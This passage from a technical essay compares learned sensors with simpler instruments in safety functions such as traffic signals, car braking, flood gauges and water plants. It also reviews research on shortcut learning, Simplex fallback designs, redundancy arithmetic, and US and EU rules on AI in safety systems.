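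The networks also rank differently on the two datasets. KAN-AD, the best method on SWaT in Zheng and colleagues' tests, scored only 0.173 on GECCO, while TimesNet scored 0.116 on SWaT and 0.458 on GECCO. A plant operator therefore can't rely on either ranking to choose a detector, and would have to test the candidates on the plant's own data, counting the events each one catches and the false alarms it raises per day.

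## What the cases share, and where learned sensing does better

The six cases make different kinds of comparison. At traffic signals and in Tesla's cars, cameras replaced a different kind of sensor. In the air-quality and water studies, both methods used sensor readings, and the main difference was the model. Uber's software replaced a narrower system that also had to recognise people, and Evolv's scanner senses metal much as a metal detector does but adds a classifier.

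| Case | Quantity wanted | What the newer system observed | Simpler alternative | Where the newer system did worse | Strength of the evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic signals | Whether a vehicle is waiting | Changes in video pixels | Inductive loop | Night, snow, fog, wet roads | Strong for older cameras: side-by-side field tests |
| Uber in Tempe | Whether someone will cross the car's path | Camera, radar and lidar signals, sorted into classes | Factory emergency braking | A person pushing a bicycle across the road at night | One crash, reconstructed in detail; the alternative was only simulated and track-tested |
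| Tesla | Rain on the glass; distance and speed of the vehicle ahead | Camera images | Infrared rain sensor; radar | Tunnels and smudges; glare, fog and dust | Weak: complaints and an open investigation, with no error rates |
| Weapons scanners | Whether a person has a weapon | Disturbance of a magnetic field, classified by software | Metal detector | Knives, laptops, binders | Weak: allegations and small pilots, with no direct comparison |
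| Air quality | Concentration of a gas | Signals from cheap sensors | Linear formula | New places, old training data | Moderate: controlled tests, but few sensors and mixed results |
| Water plants | Whether there is an attack or fault | Readings from many sensors over time | Principal component analysis (PCA) | No particular condition; the networks' lead shrank under stricter scoring | Moderate: repeatable benchmarks with serious flaws |

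Learning can't fully explain these failures. The traffic cameras followed hand-written rules, and programmers probably also wrote the rule that made Uber's software discard a pedestrian's earlier positions.

### Cues that only usually accompany the quantity

A trained model uses whatever in its inputs helps it match the labels. *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen et al., 2020) defines a shortcut as a decision rule that does well on examples like those in training but fails under other conditions. In the paper's demonstration, a small network was trained to tell pictures of stars from pictures of moons. In training, the stars were always at the top right or bottom left, and the moons at the top left or bottom right. The network did very well on new pictures with the same layout, but no better than guessing once the positions changed. It had learned to classify by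 position rather than shape, and the original test couldn't reveal this because both rules gave the right answers.

The same thing happened with a network that detected pneumonia in X-rays and did surprisingly badly at new hospitals. It had learned to recognise the hospital, for instance from a metal token visible in the scan, and could make a reasonable guess based on how common pneumonia was there.

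Of the six cases, the ozone network most closely fits the pattern of shortcut learning, because it could infer low ozone from the carbon monoxide in car exhaust. Tesla's wipers, which came on in tunnels, look like another example. Traffic cameras that misclassified reflected headlights as cars made a similar error, but programmers had chosen the cue they used. Shortcuts don't explain Uber's tracking rule, and there is no sign that they explain the water results.

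D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020), in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, added that training may pick a bad rule even when a good one fits the data equally well. They call a training procedure underspecified if it can produce many models that score the same on held-out data from the same source. In an invented example, an ozone sensor's signal s and the temperature t, both scaled from 0 to 1, exactly match the ozone level throughout the training month. Every formula of the form

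ozone = ws + (1 − w)t

is then perfect, whatever the weight w. On a hot day with clean air, s might be 0.3 and t 0.9. The formula gives the correct 0.3 if w is 1, but 0.6 if w is 0.5 and 0.9 if w is 0. Nothing in the training data favours one weight, so the result can depend on something as arbitrary as the random numbers at the start of training.

D'Amour and colleagues found this effect in image recognition, medical imaging, language processing and patient risk prediction. Networks that differed only in their random starting point scored similarly on ordinary tests but differently on stress tests, which check performance under conditions that matter in use.

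They distinguish this from a mismatch between the training data and the task. For example, a network for diagnosing skin cancer relied on the ink marks that doctors had drawn around suspicious lesions. The marks carried information that the picture of the skin might not, so any model with the best possible score had to use them, and every retrained copy would share the fault. Retraining a model several times and comparing the copies under new conditions can distinguish the two problems. The ozone results don't show which one applied.

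Both papers predate today's large vision-language models, which learn from vast collections of pictures and text before being adapted to a task. *Knowledge-Guided Floodwater Level Reasoning for Cloud-Edge Collaborative Monitoring* (Zhou, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested how well old and new kinds of model sort pictures of flooded streets into four depth bands. Some test pictures came from the same sources as the training set, and others came from street cameras in Tianjin, China, that had supplied no training pictures.

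Seven conventional image classifiers lost between 14 and 21 percentage points of accuracy on the Tianjin pictures. The classifier that did best on those pictures fell from 88 to 74 percent. Ten vision-language models with no training on the flood pictures lost only 3 points on average, though their results ranged from a 14-point gain to a 16-point loss. Most of the classifiers' loss therefore probably came from the change of scene rather than from the Tianjin pictures being harder, which supports the warnings of 2020.

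Vision-language models trained on the flood pictures lost only 3 to 7 points. The best of these, HydroReasoner, fell from 92 to 87.6 percent. It estimates depth step by step from reference objects, for example by judging how far the water comes up a car's wheel. A version trained to answer without the steps still reached 84.5 percent in Tianjin, so most of HydroReasoner's lead over the classifiers must come from something else, such as its size and broad earlier training. Geirhos and colleagues had warned that larger data sets rarely remove shortcuts, but these results suggest that broad earlier training can at least reduce the drop in performance when the scene changes.

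### Hand's case for simple models

Hand (2006), in *Classifier Technology and the Illusion of Progress*, had already given a more general reason to distrust small gains from elaborate models. If d readings each have correlation τ with the quantity wanted and correlation ρ with one another, the share of its variance that they leave unexplained is

V(d) = 1 − dτ²/(1 + (d − 1)ρ).

When τ and ρ are both 0.5, the first reading explains 25 percent of the variance, and the second, third and fourth add 8.3, 4.2 and 2.5 percentage points. Each later reading adds less because it largely repeats the earlier ones, although alone it would explain as much as the first.

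Hand argued that refining a model also brings diminishing returns. On ten randomly chosen data sets, he compared linear discriminant analysis, a method from the 1930s, with the best published result he could find. The old method achieved between 85 and 100 percent of the best method's improvement over always guessing the most common class.

The remaining gain comes from the finer details of the training data, which are the most likely to change. Hand trained a decision tree and a linear classifier on early customers of a British bank to predict who would default on a loan, then tested both on customers up to the 60,000th. The tree did better at first, but its lead had begun to fade by about the 40,000th customer. Because the loans ran for two years, the bank would not have had the outcomes it needed to build the tree until about then.

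The ageing carbon dioxide sensors are a close parallel, because their drift reduced the network's accuracy far more than the linear formula's. Fog and glare also change the conditions, but they remove information from the camera's image, so a simpler model using the same image might do no better. Distribution shift explains little about the failures in Tempe and at school entrances, because neither jaywalkers nor laptops were new there.

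Hand's way of measuring progress is less suitable for a safety function. On one of the ten data sets, the linear method achieved 91 percent of the possible improvement but made errors 8.3 percent of the time, compared with 1.4 percent for the best method. If each error is a missed pedestrian, that sixfold difference matters more than the 91 percent. Hand acknowledged the difference but replied that small gaps in error rate may vanish once real conditions differ from the test.

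Other statisticians were divided. Friedman (2006), in *Comment*, agreed that researchers oversell new methods but said that this doesn't rule out important progress. Stine, in *Comment*, had expected more examples of complex models failing. Holte (2006), in *Elaboration on Two Points*, offered more evidence for simple rules but also described an exception to Hand's argument, a way to compare classifiers without knowing how serious each kind of error is. Hand, in *Rejoinder*, accepted that there had been substantial advances and that the ratio of error rates might be a sensible measure for software that reads zip codes, a task where he thought conditions hardly change.

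### Average error and missing baselines

Hand also observed that people often fit a model by one criterion, judge it by another and use it for a purpose that matches neither. This can happen without a neural network. In *Cost-Effective Radar Sensors for Field-Based Water Level Monitoring with Sub-Centimeter Accuracy*, Zavei-Boroda, Minear and colleagues (2026) left two small radars above a body of water for three days and searched for the filter settings that gave each the lowest mean squared error. For one radar, those settings produced an almost constant reading while the water slowly fell. Its RMSE was still only about 1 cm because the level had changed so little. A gauge with those settings could look accurate while the water level was nearly steady but fail to track a flood.

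When signals are noisy, fitting a model to minimise squared error also tends to pull its readings towards the average. This happens in linear models as well as neural networks, and may be why the air-quality sensors in Los Angeles read too low when pollution peaked. There is little evidence for this cause in the other cases, because Tesla, Evolv and Uber have not published how they weighted different errors in training.

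A weak or missing baseline can hide that a simpler device would do better, though it doesn't make a device fail. Hand noted that inventors often test their own methods and know how to get the most out of them. In the water studies, point adjustment hid the strength of simple methods. The weapons scanners and Istanbul's traffic cameras have no published side-by-side test.

### Counting vehicles from a bridge's vibrations

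A neural network clearly did better than a simple method at counting vehicles on a highway bridge in Switzerland (Wu, Jian and colleagues, 2025, *Automating Traffic Monitoring with SHM Sensor Networks via Vision-Supervised Deep Learning*). The study used eight accelerometers, which measure vibration, and eight strain gauges, which measure how far the structure stretches under load. The simple method, peak detection, counts the bumps in the strain signal and uses their height to tell trucks from cars. Bumps merge when vehicles travel close together, and a truck can hide a car in the next lane because it strains the structure under both lanes.

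The researchers trained a graph neural network to separate these effects. It first extracts features from each sensor's signal, then passes them between sensors along links that follow the bridge's structure. It learns how much weight to give each neighbouring sensor's features. The table shows results for 20 hours of traffic. Accuracy is the overlap between the predicted and labelled hourly counts, divided by that overlap plus all the vehicles wrongly added or left out.

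| | Average error per hour, peak detection | Average error per hour, network | Accuracy, peak detection | Accuracy, network |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cars, slow lane | 139.6 | 9.7 | 87.1% | 99.1% |
| Trucks, slow lane | 24.8 | 2.8 | 67.9% | 94.8% |
| Cars, overtaking lane | 106 | 18.0 | 88.7% | 98.0% |
| Trucks, overtaking lane | 0.55 | 0.62 | 35.3% | 36.7% |

Wu and colleagues tuned the peak detector's thresholds to minimise its error, which made it a reasonable baseline. But the labels for both training and testing came from a roadside camera and a second neural network. That system was 98 percent accurate in a ten-minute check, which at this bridge's traffic levels would have included only about a dozen trucks. The 99 percent in the table therefore measures agreement with the camera system, and the network being tested may have learned some of that system's mistakes. Those mistakes are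 unlikely to explain a 27-point advantage on trucks in the slow lane.

The test covered one bridge for one week in August and excluded nighttime, when the camera couldn't identify vehicles reliably. Strain gauges don't need light, so the network may well work at night too.

The last row of the table shows another effect of training for average error. Only 40 of the 69,849 training samples contained a truck in the overtaking lane, so missing these trucks added little to the network's average error, even though the researchers gave rare classes more weight in training. They say the network consistently predicted zero, but a version that used strain signals alone must also have reported trucks that weren't there. Its errors came to 319 percent of the true number of trucks, whereas always predicting zero would give 100 percent.

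The bridge results also fit Hand's argument about diminishing returns. A much simpler neural network, using eight summary statistics of each strain signal, such as its maximum and standard deviation, reached 97.9 percent accuracy for cars and 91.5 percent for trucks in the slow lane. In both cases, it achieved 88 percent of the full network's improvement over peak detection.

### Flood gauges and flood pictures

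The other radar in the three-day test did much better than the one with the constant reading. Its RMSE against a pressure gauge in the water was 2.8 mm across 114 recordings. This figure probably understates the error, because Zavei-Boroda and colleagues chose the filter settings using the same recordings and compared changes in level instead of the level itself. In two short tests of its absolute reading, the radar was off by 1.0 and 3.3 cm. That is accurate enough to close a barrier at a chosen depth, but nobody tested the radar in a flood, with waves and floating debris.

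A gauge measures the water level at one place, and most stretches of river don't have one. *Wavelet-Guided Water-Level Estimation for ISAC* (Salari, Wu and colleagues, 2025) reports that the United States has about 8,000 river gauges for 5 million kilometres of waterways, or one for every 625 kilometres. A gauge with solar power and a modem costs more than $2,000, and floating logs can tear it from its mount. Cheaper radar chips would reduce only part of that cost.

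Street cameras already cover many places without gauges, but they measure depth more coarsely. The Tianjin test contained 250 pictures in each of Zhou and colleagues' four bands: dry, below 15 cm, 15 to 30 cm and above 30 cm. HydroReasoner placed only five of the 500 deeper floods in the two lower bands. It classed 40 of the 250 floods below 15 cm, but no dry streets, as at least 15 cm deep. It also put 40 of the 250 floods of 15 to 30 cm in the deepest band, so it would be a poor way to control a barrier that has to close at 30 cm, but it could be very useful for warning drivers which streets have flooded.

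A learned system can also come close to a gauge's precision. Salari and colleagues estimated the level of a tidal river from the strength of ordinary mobile-phone signals. The radio waves reach the receiver both directly and by reflection off the water. As the water rises, the reflected path changes length, so the two waves alternately reinforce and cancel each other. A small neural network converted the resulting changes in signal strength into a water level, with an RMSE of 0.8 cm across 420 metres of open river. At a site with vegetation and boats in the way, the error was 1.7 cm after brief retraining. The method is attractive because phone masts stand above most floods and have backup power. But the researchers designed the network's inputs to pick out the rhythm of the tide, which a flood doesn't follow.

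Estimates of traffic on roads without counters lose more precision. *Capacity-Aware Deep Learning for Generalizable Traffic Volume Estimation Across Links and Cities* (Hein, De Nunzio et al., 2026) uses vehicle speeds, road features and the weather to estimate hourly traffic on every road in a city. Its neural network was off by an average of 50 percent on roads in Lyon that it had not trained on, and by 53 percent in Nantes, where it had not trained at all. The network multiplies a road's estimated capacity by a fraction between 0 and 1, so its traffic estimate can't exceed that capacity. Without that structure, the errors rose to about 61 and 60 percent. Estimates this rough can help planners map air pollution across a city, but a traffic signal can't use them to detect a single waiting car.

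### When a learned sensor is the better choice

Learned sensing is most useful when no simpler instrument measures the required quantity where it is needed. A loop can detect a car at the stop line, and radar can measure the distance to a truck. But nothing on the Swiss bridge directly measured how many cars were in each lane, and the simple method of inferring it from strain failed when signals overlapped. Weapons detection is a similar case, because a metal detector can't distinguish a gun from a laptop. A trained classifier is therefore a reasonable idea at a school entrance, even if Evolv's is unproven.

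Stable conditions also favour a learned model. The bridge's sensors stayed where they were, and the test days came from the same week as the training days. The air-quality networks tended to be more dependable when the place and season had changed little since training. A car's forward camera, by contrast, has to work in whatever weather and light the car meets.

The remaining condition is that wide coverage matters more than a limit on the error at each point. In a hypothetical city with 1,000 low-lying streets, all have cameras and 20 also have flood gauges. A storm floods 50 streets at random. Perfect gauges would detect one of these floods on average, while cameras that detect 80 percent of floods would detect 40. The cameras are far better for a city-wide warning. But if they controlled the barrier at a single underpass, they would leave the road open in one flood out of five, and detecting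 floods elsewhere would not protect drivers there.

The water-plant results are the hardest to explain this way. PCA and the networks used readings from the same fixed sensors and had the same coverage, but neither did better on every data set.

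## Designs and rules that keep a dependable measurement behind a safety function

A city can use cameras to warn drivers about flooded streets and a pressure gauge to close the barrier at the underpass. Aircraft designers have long divided work this way, using a capable but less predictable system for most of the job and a simpler one that takes over where a mistake would be dangerous.

### A simple controller behind a complex one

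Lui Sha set out the general design, the Simplex architecture, in his 2001 paper *Using Simplicity to Control Complexity*. A complex component runs the system until a monitor detects that the system is close to a safety limit. The monitor then switches control to a simple component that engineers have verified. Crenshaw (2008), in a thesis that Sha supervised, describes this as combining two algorithms to get the safety of one and the features of the other.

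*Integrate Mixed-Criticality Components with Formalized Architectural Patterns* (Sha, 2008) illustrates the idea with sorting. Suppose programmers can prove that a slow sorting program is correct but can't prove it for a fast one. They let the fast program rearrange the list, but not add, delete or alter any item. A checker then reads through the list once to check that it is in order. If the order is wrong or the fast program runs out of time, the slow program does the sorting, so the final list is correct whether or not the fast program works.

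A command to a pump or a rudder is harder to check, because there may be no quick way to tell whether it is the right one. Sha's monitor therefore accepts a command if it would leave the system in a state that the simple controller could still keep stable, and rejects it otherwise.

In an invented example, a learned controller fills a water tank when electricity is cheap, and the tank overflows at 5 metres. The pump raises the level by 2 cm a minute and takes 90 seconds to stop. The monitor checks the level once a minute, and the gauge may read up to 4 cm low. After a check that only just passes, the water can rise for another two and a half minutes, or 5 cm. Adding the gauge's error gives 9 cm, so the simple controller has to take over at a reading of 4.91 metres. Below that reading, no mistake by the learned controller can cause an overflow.

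That calculation depends on knowing the gauge's error. If the level came from a camera model that sometimes reads 20 cm low, the tank could already be overflowing when the reading reached 4.91 metres. Simplex protects against bad commands, but not against a bad measurement that the monitor also relies on.

According to Sha, the simple part must be protected from corruption by faults in the complex part, run on time, and work despite every fault the designers have planned for. Volvo's emergency braking had its own sensors and software, so it could have come close to meeting the first condition in Uber's test car, but Uber had switched it off.

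Sha uses the Boeing 777 as a working example. Its normal flight controller runs sophisticated software written for that aircraft. A secondary controller uses control laws from the older 747, which had been in service for more than 25 years when Sha wrote. The normal controller is supposed to keep the aircraft within the range of conditions that the secondary one can handle, so it can't use any manoeuvre from which the simpler secondary controller couldn't recover.

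A second complex controller would not necessarily work as well as a simple one. In *Using Simplicity to Control Complexity*, a set of seminar slides on the 2001 paper, Foo notes that splitting development effort between different versions can raise or lower reliability. According to Sha's analysis, having a simple, reliable core that handles the critical functions matters more than the degree of diversity.

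### What a second channel buys

A channel is everything from the sensor to the decision to act. If each of two channels fails to respond to one emergency in 100, and their failures are independent, both fail in one emergency in 10,000. Real channels usually share some causes of failure. Engineers often write β for the share of each channel's failures that strike both at once. With p as the chance that one channel fails, the chance that both fail is about

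βp + ((1 − β)p)².

The first term covers shared failures and the second covers coincidences. With p at 0.01, the results are:

| Share of failures in common (β) | Both channels fail |
|---|---|
| None | 1 emergency in 10,000 |
| 1% | 1 in about 5,050 |
| 10% | 1 in about 925 |
| 50% | 1 in about 200 |

When a tenth of failures are shared by both channels, they account for more than nine in ten of the double failures. Even if engineers eliminated every independent fault in both channels, the pair would still fail once in 1,000 emergencies. Choosing a second channel with different weaknesses usually helps more. Two cameras behind one windscreen are exposed to the same fog, glare and dirt, and when a camera monitors its own view, nearly everything that impairs the camera can also impair the monitoring. A camera and a radar have less in common, but they may still depend on the same power supply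 and software.

The second channel also adds false alarms. Suppose each channel brakes unnecessarily on 1,000 trips in a million. If either can trigger the brakes, the rate nearly doubles, to 1,999 trips in a million. Designers can require both channels to agree, but then a failure in either one can prevent a necessary stop. This table compares the options, assuming independent failures.

| Rule for braking | Missed, per million emergencies | False alarms, per million trips |
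|---|---|---|
| One channel | 10,000 | 1,000 |
| Either of two | 100 | 1,999 |
| Both of two | 19,900 | 1 |
| Any two of three | 298 | 3 |
| Main channel or a cautious backup | 1,000 | 1,100 |

The backup in the last row acts only in clear cases. It misses one emergency in ten, far too many for a channel working alone, but it brakes falsely on only one trip in 10,000. Adding it cuts missed emergencies by 90% and raises false alarms by 10%. A backup much less capable than the main system can therefore be worth having, as long as it seldom acts without cause and fails for different reasons.

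### Four soft tyres

US regulators had to decide whether a car may infer its tyre pressures instead of measuring them directly. After Firestone tyres failed on Ford vehicles in a series of fatal crashes, Congress passed a law in 2000 requiring new cars to warn drivers of a significantly underinflated tyre. Carmakers could use a direct system, with a pressure sensor and radio transmitter in each wheel, or an indirect system, which infers pressure from the wheel-speed sensors that a car with anti-lock brakes already has.

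Wheel speed is a proxy for pressure. A wheel of rolling radius r turns at a rate ω = v/r when the car travels at speed v, and a soft tyre has a slightly smaller rolling radius, so it turns a little faster. Speed alone reveals nothing, because the car has no sufficiently exact independent measure of v. A typical early system therefore compared the wheels with one another, using the difference between the two diagonals:

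D = (front left + rear right) − (front right + rear left).

In a bend, both outside wheels speed up, but they are on different diagonals, so the effect on D, the difference between the two diagonal sums of wheel speeds, largely cancels. One soft tyre that turns half a percent too fast changes D by half a percent of a wheel's speed, which software can detect over a few minutes of driving. But two equally soft tyres on the same side or the same axle also cancel, and if all four are equally soft, D is zero. That last case is common because tyres lose air gradually and an owner who doesn't check tyre pressure lets all four go soft.

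In 2002 NHTSA let carmakers choose between two requirements for the first few years. Their systems had to detect either a 25 percent loss of pressure in any combination of tyres or a 30 percent loss in a single tyre. Indirect systems of the time could meet only the second option. The White House budget office had pressed for that option, arguing that indirect systems were cheap and might encourage carmakers to fit anti-lock brakes, which could save lives in other ways.

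Consumer groups sued. In August 2003, in *Public Citizen v. Mineta*, a federal appeals court ruled that the law required a system able to monitor all four tyres, and that the single-tyre option was unlawful. NHTSA issued a new standard in 2005. It requires a car to warn the driver within 20 minutes when one to four tyres are at least 25 percent below the recommended pressure. The car must also warn of a malfunction in the monitoring system.

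The new standard still allowed systems that infer tyre pressure indirectly. Developers improved these systems by also analysing each wheel's vibration, whose frequency changes with tyre pressure, and Honda and other carmakers have sold cars that use them in the United States. The systems still need a reference, so the driver has to inflate the tyres using an ordinary gauge and then have the car store the current behaviour as normal. If all four tyres are soft at that point, the car stores the behaviour of soft tyres as normal. Direct sensors avoid that problem, but their batteries run out after several years.

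NHTSA's 2005 test worked because it included the case the proxy couldn't detect. The older systems would always have passed a test with one soft tyre.

### When a model may replace a gas analyser

The US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) took a similar approach to chimney emissions in Performance Specification 16, adopted in 2009. Many industrial plants have to monitor pollutants such as nitrogen oxides continuously, usually with an analyser that samples the exhaust gas. A predictive system instead estimates emissions from readings such as fuel flow, temperature and oxygen, using a formula or a neural network fitted to past data.

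EPA accepts a predictive system if it agrees with a reference method, meaning a prescribed measurement of the actual gas. Testers run both side by side and calculate the relative accuracy,

RA = (|d| + c)/R × 100 percent,

where d is the average difference between prediction and measurement, R is the average measurement, and c is a margin for the uncertainty in d. For nine runs, c is 2.306 times the standard deviation of the differences, divided by 3. Between 10 and 100 ppm, RA may be no more than 20 percent.

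If a boiler emits 60 ppm on average and the differences have a standard deviation of 4 ppm, c is about 3.1. A model that reads 3 ppm too high then has an RA of about 10 percent and passes, while one that reads 10 ppm too high has an RA of about 22 percent and fails. The RA includes the full bias, but averaging over the runs reduces the effect of scatter.

If a plant uses the model to show continuous compliance with an emission limit, the first test needs at least 27 runs, nine each at low, normal and high levels of a key operating condition. The plant also has to state the range of every input used to develop the model, and readings made outside those ranges don't count as quality-assured data. The stated ranges are similar to the operating conditions listed on a calibrated instrument's specification sheet.

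Checks continue for as long as the plant uses the model. The system must check for failed input sensors every day. In the first year, testers compare the model's output with a portable analyser or the reference method each quarter. They also carry out a full nine-run test every year. Plants with a clean record can later make fewer checks between the annual tests.

Casey and Hannigan's air-quality sensors would have benefited from a similar schedule of checks, since their neural network went wrong mainly when the sensors had aged. A predictive monitor that starts to drift the day after a check may be wrong for three months, but a regulator can correct the records afterwards. The same schedule would do much less for a braking system, because the harm from missing a pedestrian can't be undone.

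### What the US braking standard tests

Under FMVSS 127, the US standard for AEB, carmakers choose which sensors to use. eCFR's *Standard No. 127; Automatic emergency braking systems for light vehicles*, the official online text, requires a car to stop without touching a stationary vehicle ahead from any speed between 10 and 80 km/h, with no help from the driver. In tests from 70 to 100 km/h, a robot standing in for the driver does some of the braking. The car must also avoid a pedestrian dummy, including in darkness.

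Another test checks for false alarms. The car drives over a steel plate of the kind used to cover holes in roadworks, which reflects radar strongly but is not an obstacle. The plate measures 2.4 by 3.7 metres and is 25 mm thick. Any automatic braking must add less than 0.25 g to the deceleration that the driver's own braking would produce.

The provision most relevant to impaired cameras requires AEB to keep checking itself for faults, including "performance degradation caused solely by sensor obstructions". AEB must show the driver a warning light when it finds a fault or reduces its own performance below the standard. But NHTSA (2024), in a reply to carmakers' petitions, explained that AEB need not detect every condition that could impair it. The agency added that tests of such warning lights typically create an obvious fault, for example by disconnecting the power. A camera's gradual loss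 of contrast in haze is much harder to detect than a loss of power.

The braking tests also leave out most of the conditions in NHTSA's Tesla investigation. Testers may not run them in rain, fog, smoke or airborne dust, or when driving towards a low sun, and the sensors have to be clean. These limits make the tests repeatable, but they also allow a car to pass without anyone measuring how well it brakes in fog.

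Carmakers may not fit a switch whose only purpose is to turn AEB off, except in police vehicles. But AEB may switch off when the driver activates another system that "will have a negative ancillary impact on AEB operation". Uber disabled Volvo's system because of interfering radars and conflicting brake commands, which sound much like such an impact. Uber was modifying a finished car for testing, so its case would raise other legal questions. The exception could still matter whenever a carmaker adds a new driving system that doesn't work well alongside its old AEB.

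Carmakers' main complaint is that the standard demands too much. They asked NHTSA to allow contact at up to 10 km/h and to let a car pass if it succeeded in, for example, five runs out of seven. NHTSA refused both requests. It estimated that allowing low-speed contact with pedestrians would lead to 2,192 more minor injuries, 34 more moderate or serious ones and one more death each year. A car that hits the dummy in one run out of five would pass a five-out-of-seven test about 85 percent of the time. The carmakers are right, though, that a reliable car could fail the standard. A car that avoids the dummy in 99 percent of runs has only a 61 percent chance of getting through 50 runs without a collision, and the standard doesn't limit the number of runs.

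They also warned that a car built to avoid all contact would brake too readily. NHTSA replied that they had given no compelling evidence of this, and that false braking results from a badly built system, not a flaw in the standard. It considered the required performance achievable. One car, priced below the market average, had met the requirements in most runs without being designed for them. In IIHS tests at 70 km/h, the share of cars that avoided a stationary target every time rose from 10 percent to 56 percent between the 2023 and 2024 model years.

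On 24 November 2026, NHTSA proposed delaying the automatic emergency braking (AEB) compliance date for large carmakers from 1 September 2029 to 1 September 2031. *Trump’s Transportation Department Extends Automatic Emergency Braking Mandate by Two Years* says that 2025 models had trouble consistently avoiding contact at high speed and in low light. The proposal would also add procedures to verify that AEB can detect a malfunction and alert the driver, which could strengthen the provision on impaired sensors. Although the announcement's title says "Extends", 2029 remains the legal date until NHTSA issues a final rule.

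According to Land Line, the agency worries that carmakers might otherwise be unable to certify some vehicles and so be barred from selling them. The carmakers' association challenged the standard in court in January 2025, but the case has been on hold almost from the start, according to National Law Review's *The Road Ahead for FMVSS 127*. Safety campaigners quoted in *Feds Want to Delay Critical Automatic Emergency Braking Tech in New Cars* (Perez, 2026) call the delay unnecessary and dangerous.

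### Advice on AI in safety functions

Two international documents deal directly with AI in safety functions, and neither is law. ISO/IEC TR 5469, published in 2024, is a technical report, which gives guidance but sets no requirements. It classifies AI technologies by how far engineers can apply existing safety standards to them. Engineers can apply the standards in full to some simple models. For others, they need additional methods to show that the model has the necessary properties, and for the rest no adequate methods are known. The report also classifies AI by its use, because a model that makes safety decisions needs stronger evidence than one that only helps engineers design the product.

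The report also describes ways to limit the risk from a model that nobody can fully verify. One is to detect when the AI can't be trusted and switch to a conventional system. Another is to add a supervisor that keeps the AI's output within safe limits. Both are closely related to Simplex. The report also discusses redundant and diverse models, which help only to the extent that their failures are independent.

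ISO/PAS 8800, also from 2024, covers AI in road vehicles. It builds on one standard for faults in a car's electronics and another for hazards that arise when everything works as designed but the design can't cope with the situation. When a camera network misses a car in dust, the hazard is mostly of the second kind. ISO/PAS 8800 requires developers to derive safety requirements for the AI, show that their data and tests cover the conditions of use, document an argument that the remaining risk is acceptable, and keep monitoring performance after release. They can use redundancy and monitoring, among other measures, but the standard doesn't require a radar behind every camera, and a carmaker may reach the required level of safety in another way.

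The most relevant advice for water plants and similar infrastructure is *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology*, which the US cybersecurity agency, CISA, issued on 3 December 2025 with agencies from Australia, Canada, Germany, the Netherlands, New Zealand and the United Kingdom. Operational technology (OT) means the computers that control physical equipment. CISA lists "OT process models drifting over time or safety-process bypasses" among the risks that operators must manage. A model can drift because pumps wear and demand changes. A bypass is more serious because it removes the interlock meant to limit the damage from a drifting model. The guidance recommends human oversight and failsafes, but there is no penalty for ignoring it.

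### What counts as a safety component in Europe

The EU's AI Act imposes binding duties, but many of them depend on whether an AI system is a "safety component". The EU changed its definition of the term in July 2026. The new wording, reproduced by artificialintelligenceact.eu, covers a component that fulfils a safety function or one that "endangers the health and safety of persons or property" if it fails.

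The European Union's amending law, *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), explains in its introduction that a system has a safety function if its provider intends it to prevent or reduce risks to people or property. Systems intended solely for convenience, automation or "service efficiency" don't have one. This gives the provider considerable influence over how a system is classified. The provider of a traffic-signal camera could describe it as a way to shorten queues, even though a driver whose car the camera misses at night may be tempted to run a red light. Regulators might still argue that the camera meets the second half of the definition because its failure endangers people. It isn't yet clear how they will apply the two halves together.

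The Act classes AI safety components as high-risk in road traffic and in the supply of water, gas, heating and electricity. It gives water pressure monitoring as an example. Providers must manage risks throughout the system's life and state its accuracy in the instructions. They must also make it robust, which they may do through redundancy, including "backup or fail-safe plans". Providers could use an independent sensor for this, but the provision doesn't require one.

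None of these duties applies yet. National Law Review reports that the 2026 law postponed them for critical infrastructure from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027. The Slovenian regulator AKOS's page *Digital omnibus on artificial intelligence* gives 2 August 2028 as the date for AI in products that already have their own EU safety laws.

The main technical requirements for AI with a safety function in a machine will be in the machinery law instead of the AI Act, according to EUROGIP's *Machinery Regulation 2023/1230* (2026). The European Commission still has to write them, under *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, Articles 2 and 3*. Cars are also largely outside the Act's direct requirements, because the EU regulates them through vehicle approval. The Commission has to take the Act's requirements into account when it writes new vehicle rules, but for now the Act wouldn't oblige a carmaker to back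 up a camera with a second sensor.

### Extra sensors cost money, fail and disagree

Whether a second sensor is worth its cost depends partly on how often the safety function is needed. Suppose a flood gauge costs $2,000, lasts ten years and backs up a barrier that has to close twice a year. If each channel fails one time in 100 and a tenth of those failures affect both channels, the gauge prevents about one failure every 56 years, at roughly $11,000 each. At an underpass that floods once in 50 years, the same gauge costs over $1 million per failure prevented, and the city could probably save more lives by spending the money elsewhere.

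Regulators make a similar calculation for whole fleets. Boursorama's *Les États-Unis proposent d'accorder aux constructeurs automobiles jusqu'en 2031*, a translated Reuters report, says NHTSA earlier estimated that FMVSS 127 would cost $354 million a year, bring net benefits of $5.8 billion to $7.3 billion over the vehicles' lifetimes, and prevent at least 360 deaths a year. Those estimates are for better AEB of any kind, so they don't show whether adding radar to a camera-only car would pay for itself.

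Backups also fail, and often nobody notices because they are idle. The University of Illinois' *Simplicity to Control Complexity*, which teaches Sha's ideas, uses a common model in which the chance that a component still works after time t is e^(−λt), where λ is its failure rate. Under this model, a gauge that fails once in ten years on average, and gives no sign of it, will be out of action about 5 percent of the time if someone tests and repairs it every year. If nobody tests it for ten years, it will be out of action for 37 percent of that time on average.

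Disagreement is the hardest of the three problems, because it can reveal that something is wrong without revealing which sensor is at fault. If there is a harmless fallback, as at a traffic signal, the designer can choose it, but a car at motorway speed has none. A third sensor allows a majority vote but adds cost. Otherwise, the designer has to decide in advance which sensor to rely on in which conditions, for example by using radar over the camera for a moving vehicle in fog, but not for stationary metal under a bridge.

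Toyota argued to NHTSA that an automatic emergency braking system with a misaligned sensor might brake when it shouldn't if the standard required it to stay on. The agency confirmed that a system may reduce its own function after detecting a malfunction, as long as it warns the driver.

Disagreements between sensors can also be useful if someone records them. The Indiana researchers found hundreds of camera errors by reviewing every long disagreement between a camera and a loop detector. An operator who keeps the old sensor running beside a new camera can do the same every week, and see how the camera performs in the first snow before relying on it alone.
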